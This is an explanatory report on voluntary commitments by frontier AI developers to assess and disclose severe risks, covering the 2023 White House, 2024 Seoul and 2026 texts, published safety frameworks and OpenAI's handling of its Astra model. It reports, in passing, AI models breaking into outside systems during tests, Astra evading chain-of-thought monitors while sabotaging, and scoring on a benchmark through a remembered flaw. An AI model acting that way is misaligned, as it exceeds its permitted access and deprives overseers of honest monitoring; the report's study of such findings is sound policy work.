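# Voluntary commitments by AI developers to assess and disclose frontier AI risks, and whether they can set a global standard

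## What have AI developers committed to, and to whom?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have publicly and voluntarily promised to look for severe risks in those models and to report what they find. Severe risks are those of harm on the scale of a biological weapon, an attack on a country's critical computer systems, or an AI system that escapes human control. Seven American companies made the first joint promise at the White House in July 2023. A wider group, with members in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, made another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Three more texts followed from Washington, Paris and London between September and December 2026.

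Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Participants at the Seoul summit used the term in roughly this way, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 fitted the definition in 2023. Developers are the companies that train such models. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because one model can serve many purposes. Nobody can list in advance everything a new model will be able to do, so developers have to look for dangerous abilities.

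A risk assessment examines what severe harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is, and how well the developer's safeguards reduce it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and securing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone who copied them could use to run the model. To test safeguards, a developer might have biologists try to get a model's help in growing a dangerous virus, first with the safeguards off and then with them on. Testing in which people play the attacker is called red-teaming.

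A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might decide that it must have new safeguards in place before releasing a model that could give a beginner real help in making a chemical weapon. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published document that also covers which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR indexes these documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model's test results appear in its system card, a report that also describes its safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

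### Three kinds of commitment

The form of a commitment determines who it is made to and who can change it. A developer's own policy, such as a safety framework, is a promise to the public that the developer can rewrite, as Anthropic can with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A joint commitment is a single text that several developers sign, usually at a government's invitation. No signatory can change the wording alone, though a developer can gradually stop following it. The White House and Seoul commitments are examples.

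An access agreement lets a government agency test a model, typically before its public release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose scientists test frontier models, works under voluntary agreements of this kind. In October 2026 the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

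Access can also depend on a party outside the agreement. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was over, and the institute wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The US government also has a voluntary framework, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, which gives it priority access to frontier models. The framework's text was still secret on 9 September, when a group of advocates asked President Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

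The forms of commitment overlap. At Seoul, each company promised governments that it would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds. This joint commitment required a framework, and each company then decided what its own would say. Two signatories can therefore both keep the Seoul promise while setting quite different thresholds.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first commitments on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists seven original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight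 Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

The full text of July is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to do eight things:

1. Red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for all major public releases in scope. They were to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, to what a model can do once it has tools or controls physical equipment, to whether it can copy itself, and to societal harms such as bias.
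2. Work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. For this they would set up or join a forum that could also develop common standards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models, by limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
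5. Develop ways for people to tell when a model has generated a sound recording or an image, such as watermarks, together with tools for checking whether a given item came from the company's own system.
6. Publish a report for every significant new public release in scope, covering the safety tests, the results of adversarial testing, the model's limitations and its effects on society.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
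8. Put frontier AI to work on large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, information sharing and public reports concern the assessment and disclosure of severe risk, and their wording leaves much to the companies' discretion. A report has to include tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". There is a good reason for the exception, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but the company alone judges what is responsible. According to the fact sheet, companies would test models before release, but the full text ties testing to major public releases without setting a deadline for finishing it. None of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests, a promise companies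 first made at Seoul.

The scope is also narrow. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the models they must surpass. It gives no measure of overall power and doesn't make clear which date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, as the named models suggest, practically every leading model since then is covered. If it means the date of each new model's release, a company doesn't have to red-team or report on a model that falls just short of the frontier. On either reading, models used only in-house are exempt from both duties, which apply to public releases, but the company must still protect their weights.

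The companies set no end date for the commitments but said they "intend" them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. They did not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same, so a company could argue that a law in one American state or in the European Union had released it from its commitments. The White House also treated the commitments as temporary in 2023, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and announcing that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Paul Scharre likewise described them as a valuable first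 step, provided that binding regulation followed.

### The texts that followed

The White House had consulted twenty other governments on its commitments and wanted an international code of conduct to accompany them. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published one in October 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. Governments wrote this code for developers to follow, whereas the White House text listed what named companies had promised to do.

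Seven months later, at Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Chinese companies, whose participation Freshfields considered particularly significant. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* recounts. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the press also calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its terms at length.

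The Paris Call of 9 November has two slightly different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted first, lists six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the company Sakana AI. The call was still open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference.

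It is unclear whether any company signed the British text, the ten Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III launched the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon present. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of these firms signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a weaker source that also cites the BBC, reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them without formally signing.

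| Text and date | Signatories | What developers must assess | What they must disclose | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies; 8 more in September 2023 | Misuse, societal and national security risks of models beyond the frontier | A public report on each significant release in scope | None; in force until regulation covers the same issues | None |
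| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Issued by the G7 governments for developers of advanced AI | Risks across a system's whole life | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | None | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies; others added later | Risks of their frontier models, against thresholds that each company sets | A safety framework with its thresholds, and how the company is carrying out the commitments | Thresholds due before the summit in France in early 2025 | None |
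| US Joint Commitment, 29 September 2026 | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) in training and deployment | Reports to a committee of the company's own board; no duty to publish audits | None reported | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies on the Dutch list | Misuse, including for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction; loss of control | Capabilities, limitations and known risks; non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | None | None |
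| UK Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Disputed; leading developers helped to draft them | Safety in general, including potential existential risks | No reporting duty | None reported | None |

Of the commitments in the table, only Seoul's set a deadline for companies to produce something. The duties do not grow steadily from one row to the next. The Paris signatories agreed to publish test findings in a common format, which goes further than anything in the 2023 White House text, while the American companies that signed in September 2026 agreed to outside audits but may keep the results private. The commitments have come to cover more of the period before a model's release. The US controls apply during training, and the Paris developers promised shutdown mechanisms that also cover training and internal use.

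### Why governments asked for promises before they had laws

Speed was the most obvious reason to seek voluntary commitments rather than binding rules. Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and by late July seven companies had agreed to a text with the administration. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding requirements would take time to pass into law, and that the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" until then. Some countries have waited a long time for such requirements. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that British rules still had gaps, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims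 and no power to stop a dangerous model.

Expertise was also scarce, and the companies held much of it. In the 2023 text, developers committed to advancing the science of testing and designing a detailed red-teaming regime, with help from outside specialists. Three years later, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, frontier developers still do much of the testing of their own models. A regulator writing detailed rules in 2023 would have had to learn from the companies it meant to regulate how to recognise a dangerous model.

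A law that lets a company release a model only if it passes a safety test needs a test that people trust, and even the experts had not agreed on one. In 2023 the White House and the companies acknowledged that evaluating models was "an open area of scientific inquiry". The problem has lasted longer than one would expect if voluntary commitments were only a stopgap. The US accord of September 2026 specifies no single testing method and no common auditor; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards. Six weeks later, the Paris signatories were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluation.

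Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in several countries more easily than laws can. Britain has no major frontier developer, so a British law would mostly have to regulate foreign companies through their sales in the country. A joint commitment can include American and Chinese companies, as the one made at Seoul did, without their governments having to agree on a law.

### What would count as a global standard

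A developer that makes a safety commitment on its own can fall behind its rivals. Suppose two developers each test a model for three months before release, and one cuts this to one month. It reaches customers first, so the other cuts its testing to keep up, though each would have been content with three months if it could have relied on its rival to do the same. In such a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its safety standard because its rivals do or may, and all end up with a lower standard than they would have chosen together. A developer's own policy offers little protection, since the developer can rewrite it when a rival pulls ahead. A joint commitment might do better if enough rivals join and can see that the others are keeping to it.

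A global standard here means a common set of practices that the leading developers in every country follow, with results that outsiders can check and compare. The texts from 2023 to 2026 contain no such definition, so the four tests below are this report's own.

1. Reach. The standard has to cover the leading developers wherever they are, since one strong company outside it can set the pace for the rest. The original White House signatories were all American. Those at Seoul had headquarters in North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East.
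2. Common content. Signatories have to owe the same things, such as tests for the same dangers and thresholds at comparable levels. Seoul is weaker here than its long list of names suggests, because each company decides for itself which risks are "intolerable".
3. Results that outsiders can check and compare. Someone other than the developer must be able to confirm a result and set it beside a rival's. The standard format and public repository promised in Paris would help with this if the signatories build them. An audit that only a company's own board reads would not.
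4. A cost for breach. A developer that breaks the standard has to lose something by it, whether through a fine, a lost contract or a damaged reputation. None of the six texts in the table contains a penalty, so for now any such cost has to come from customers, investors, the press, or laws that governments wrote for other purposes.

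## How is publishing or sharing a risk assessment supposed to reduce risk?

A risk assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The developer can add safeguards or hold the model back, and outsiders who learn the results can press it to do so, copy its precautions or prepare their own defences. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 provide for both kinds of action. The first six of their eight paragraphs deal mostly with what a company does internally, and the last two with what it tells outsiders.

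### The Seoul commitments as a procedure

Under the text that the UK government announced, a signatory first assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I). It has to consider what the model can do, how people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.

The company also sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduce it (paragraph II). It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples of what would cross them, and tracks how close its models are to them. A threshold can be a capability, an estimate of risk or a combination of factors, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. The company then explains how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep the risk below the threshold, including protection for the weights of unreleased models (paragraph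 III).

Under Paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company continues to develop or deploy it only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. "In the extreme", where no safeguards can do this, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the strongest promise in the text, and without it the earlier steps would require a company to do little more than measure and describe risk.

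The company also promises to keep improving its methods (paragraph V), to give people inside the organisation the roles, responsibilities and resources to carry out the other commitments (paragraph VI), and to publish how it is doing all this (paragraph VII). It promises to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models and checking that it follows its own framework (paragraph VIII), so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

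The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, and each time the company decides what is appropriate. It qualifies testing before and during training, the use of evaluation results, the role of governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments.

A company can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Trade secrets aren't automatically exempt, because the company has to weigh them against the public's interest in knowing. But the company makes this judgment itself, and outsiders can't see what it has left out. It should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate".

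Signatories' most important discretion is set out before the numbered paragraphs: their approaches to all eight "may evolve in the future", as long as they announce the changes and give their reasons. They had good reason to want this flexibility in 2024, when the science of testing was young and any fixed list of tests would soon have been out of date. But it also means that a developer could raise a threshold just as a model was about to cross it and still keep the commitment, provided it published an explanation. How much the commitment constrains developers therefore depends largely on whether anyone reads the explanation and objects.

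### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is one example of this procedure. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

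Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Zero-days are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

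OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI staff run automated tests on every model that the framework covers and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, using "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including the test scores and how reliable the tests are. It then reads a report on safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting them. The board can reverse his decision,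 but nobody outside the company has a vote.

Because OpenAI published the framework, outsiders could criticise it before any model put it to the test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objected to its emphasis on automation, since a model might make human attackers far more effective before it could replace them. It also found it unclear how much assurance about safeguards OpenAI would regard as enough, a question that came up again in September 2026.

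### From High to Critical in seven months

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why. OpenAI had looked at past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do it on a large scale. It tested for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

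OpenAI also described limits on what a pass could show. The hacking contests in the first test followed scripted paths, the consistency test covered only web applications, and the simulated network in the third had no defenders to notice an intruder. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but would treat it as High because it couldn't rule this out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was firmer on X, where he called it the first model that "hits 'high'".

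Under the framework, OpenAI now needed strong safeguards against misuse before release, tighter security, and safeguards against the model's misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. It published the classification, the tests and their limitations on the day of release. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership were responsible for the decision. They had reviewed the results of previous models and judged that those models fell short of High.

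OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. The notice cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

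OpenAI's actions in August are harder to reconcile with its framework. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model was High. If it had applied the same reasoning to Astra, it would have had to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. Instead, it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In OpenAI's defence, the framework required a halt only until the company specified the safeguards, and it announced new controls the same day. But the framework set out detailed security practices only for High models, and OpenAI had written in it that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a plan. Outsiders can notice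 the discrepancy because OpenAI published both the rule and an account of what it did.

OpenAI reported that the tighter security among its August measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

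The cyber threshold only partly explains the slowdown. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and the two-week pause followed that incident. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for its new approach, so we can't tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed the company down.

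OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The most persuasive evidence came from tests in which experts had Astra attack widely used software, deliberately without hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, Astra produced a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

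Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since both definitions of Critical concern well-defended targets, someone with only Irregular's results might have hesitated to apply the label. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' findings and chose the stricter classification.

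OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical label. The company's framework allows this if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the leadership decided that they did after the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities, with plans to extend access to people who defend computer systems.

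Outsiders can compare OpenAI's evidence with its published definition of Critical, but they have much less basis for judging the safeguards, because the framework gives no figure for what counts as sufficient. In one set of tests, OpenAI asked for forbidden help with cyberattacks using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. This is a large improvement, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But readers of the framework can't tell whether 91.5% is good enough, or what percentage would have led OpenAI to withhold the model. OpenAI's leadership relied on a fuller internal report, but the public has only a summary.

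### Who might act on a disclosure, and what they need

Disclosure may reduce risk partly by helping staff argue against a risky release. If the company has already published a threshold, they only have to persuade their managers that a model meets it, not that the model is dangerous in general. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches. OpenAI also judged Astra by almost the same definition of Critical that it had published seventeen months earlier. A published threshold helps staff only if it is precise enough for colleagues to agree on when a model meets it, and if staff can see the results and object without risking their jobs.

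A duty to publish may also make a company handle bad results more carefully, since it will have to explain them. When OpenAI released its new flagship product, Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) included the awkward disclosure that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra had more control over that text, and when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes avoid detection. Six days later OpenAI amended the system card, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". But a company also chooses which tests to run, so a candid system card can still omit the tests that would have embarrassed the company most.

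Customers could reward a safer developer if they could tell which developer was safer. The refusal rates above compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model on a set of requests that OpenAI chose, so they don't help a buyer choose between OpenAI and Google. Comparing OpenAI's models over time can also mislead, because the company changes its tests. OpenAI warns in its system card that many scores in earlier cards are not directly comparable with the new ones.

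Customers would also have to value safety enough to accept its drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A business whose work keeps getting interrupted might prefer a rival model with looser safeguards. Customer pressure can therefore lower standards as well as raise them, particularly when the people a cyberattack would harm are not the ones buying the model.

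Investors would need reason to think that a poor risk assessment will cost them money, whether through lawsuits, lost contracts or a ban. Researchers and engineers may have more influence, because developers compete to hire them and they can understand a system card. But they too need results they can compare across developers, and they need a safer employer to move to.

Competing developers borrow from one another's published methods. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on Meta's framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which include capability thresholds.

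A company can copy the structure of a framework without copying its strictness. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's threshold, in the passage that METR quotes, depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If other models start giving good advice on growing pathogens for free, a new model adds less that is unique and is less likely to reach Meta's threshold, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline does not change. Publication lets outsiders find such differences, but only if someone compares the documents.

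A developer can also respond to a rival by relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to do this if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Confirming the rival's conduct and staying more protective both require knowing a good deal about the rival's safeguards, so one company's disclosure affects how far another can lower its own.

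Regulators can learn from published frameworks which dangers developers test for and what thresholds they consider workable. METR compares passages from the companies' policies with a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it and comply with it. The passages closely resemble the law, and companies had been publishing such policies since September 2023, so it seems likely that lawmakers drew on them, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove it. To learn much from a disclosure, a regulator needs specialists who can interpret it, enough detail to repeat a test, and an account of failures, which companies have the least reason to describe fully.

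### Publication compared with confidential sharing

Publication reaches everyone discussed in the previous section, but it also reaches attackers. When Astra found new flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI told the organisations that maintain the products and withheld the products' names and the methods of attack from the public. This gave the maintainers time to repair the flaws before anyone else could use them. Private disclosure was clearly better than publication in this case because the people who could reduce the risk were few and easy to identify.

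OpenAI uses its scenarios for biological attacks to test its safeguards and has shown them to selected outside experts, but it doesn't publish them. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold information than safety, since it mainly benefits the company, although a detailed description of how to train a dangerous model could also help someone build one without safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows redactions for either safety or intellectual property. Unless OpenAI says which reason applies, a reader can't tell whether it left information out of a system card to protect the public or itself.

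Confidential access also allows deeper testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra that would answer dangerous questions instead of refusing them. Testing such a version is the best way to find out what information a model can provide, but no company could safely offer one to the public.

The UK's AI Security Institute also had early access to Astra, and OpenAI's system card includes some of its findings. Because monitors rely on reading a model's written reasoning, the institute measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing any. The limit was problems that take about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade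 monitoring. But it had little time, couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, and did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors.

This combination of private access and a published summary is valuable because it let the institute examine an unreleased model and let the public learn about both the finding and its limits. But the summary appeared in the developer's own document, and readers don't know what else the institute told the company or whether it would have preferred a delay.

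Government access also depends on developers' cooperation. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In the United States, the AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

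Companies share some information only with each other, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the kind the 2023 White House commitments called for. Sharing is most obviously useful for jailbreaks, because a trick that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and a private warning lets the second company prepare without making the trick public. OpenAI reports that it is working with industry partners on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Each company has to trust that the others will warn it in return. Outsiders can't see what the companies tell each other, so they can't know whether the exchange is raising standards or just helping the companies settle on one that suits them.

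### The American testing framework

The American arrangement is the most secretive. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, the government can access a model up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees. The order also provides for a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests whose contents stay secret. Nobody has to say which developers have taken part, and the framework with the detailed terms was still unpublished in September.

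There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A realistic test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information about building one. Secret tests also give more reliable results, because developers can't train their models on the questions. OpenAI ran into the problem with public tests when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but got in through a different one that it remembered and that others had already documented. OpenAI suspected that the perfect score was inflated and built another test from flaws that had become public too recently for Astra to have learned about them.

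None of this justifies keeping the framework or the list of participants secret. Exam boards keep the questions secret until the exam but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The government could likewise publish the risks it tests for, how long it has access to models, and what happens when officials find a serious problem. Publishing this would not help anyone build a weapon. Naming the companies that submitted models for testing would not expose trade secrets either, because it reveals nothing about how the models work.

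Because of this secrecy, almost nobody can act on the results. If a developer releases a model without comment, the public can't tell whether officials tested it and found nothing, tested it and objected, or never saw it. Customers and investors can't penalise a developer for refusing to take part, or reward it for cooperating unless it announces that it did. Rivals can't copy a standard they haven't read. Officials do learn from the tests, and can warn the people who defend critical systems. But because the programme is voluntary, they can only try to persuade a developer to delay a dangerous model, without the public pressure that a published objection would bring.

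## Have developers done what they committed to do?

Judging whether the commitments have worked requires evidence on whether developers have published safety frameworks, how demanding those frameworks are, and whether developers behave differently because of them. A developer can publish a framework that requires very little, ignore a demanding one, or follow a demanding one while doing only what it would have done anyway. Researchers have counted the frameworks and graded their contents in detail. They know less about how companies behave, and very little about how much of that behaviour the commitments caused.

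### Who has published a framework

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, checked the sixteen original signatories and announced on 19 February that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, divides the Midas Project's results into six companies that complied fully, four that complied in part and six that fell short.

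The Midas Project judged companies against the whole commitment, so a company could publish a framework and still fall short, as Meta did. METR counts only which signatories have published a framework for severe risks. In mid-March 2025 it listed eleven of the twenty companies that had signed by then, including xAI, which had published only a draft. By December 2025 xAI had finished its framework, and NVIDIA had published its own, bringing the count to twelve.

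METR also compared the contents of the twelve frameworks. The table below shows its count alongside three of the elements it looked for: thresholds, conditions under which the company would stop deploying a model, and conditions under which it would stop developing one. These elements correspond to the core of the Seoul text.

| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
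| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework that lacks at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| A different document on AI safety or governance | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

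Only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with all three elements. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks set no conditions for halting development, Magic's sets none for halting deployment, and Cohere's has none of the three elements. This count may be slightly too strict on thresholds, because METR looked for capability thresholds, while the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk. The missing conditions for halting are harder to excuse because they are part of the strongest commitment in the text.

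People also disagree about how many signatories have failed to publish. METR names six. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists eight, presumably because it also counts IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Eight seems fairer, because neither company's document explains how it would manage severe risks from a frontier model.

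Some of the missing companies had less time than others. Four of the twenty joined after the Seoul summit, and the UK government was still adding names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. But lack of time has since become a weaker excuse. In June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading developers. The index doesn't include the other four companies in the table's last row.

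### How much the frameworks ask of a company

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company finds risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

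On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter and 100% if it handles it in an exemplary way. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack or a sum of economic damage from a cyberattack.

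Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are less bad than they look, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against ones with decades of practice. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. When the researchers combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, the total was 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting provisions that its competitors have already written.

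Some gaps run through nearly all the frameworks:

- **Unknown dangers.** No framework scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that it doesn't already list. This is a serious omission for a technology whose abilities developers can't predict in full.
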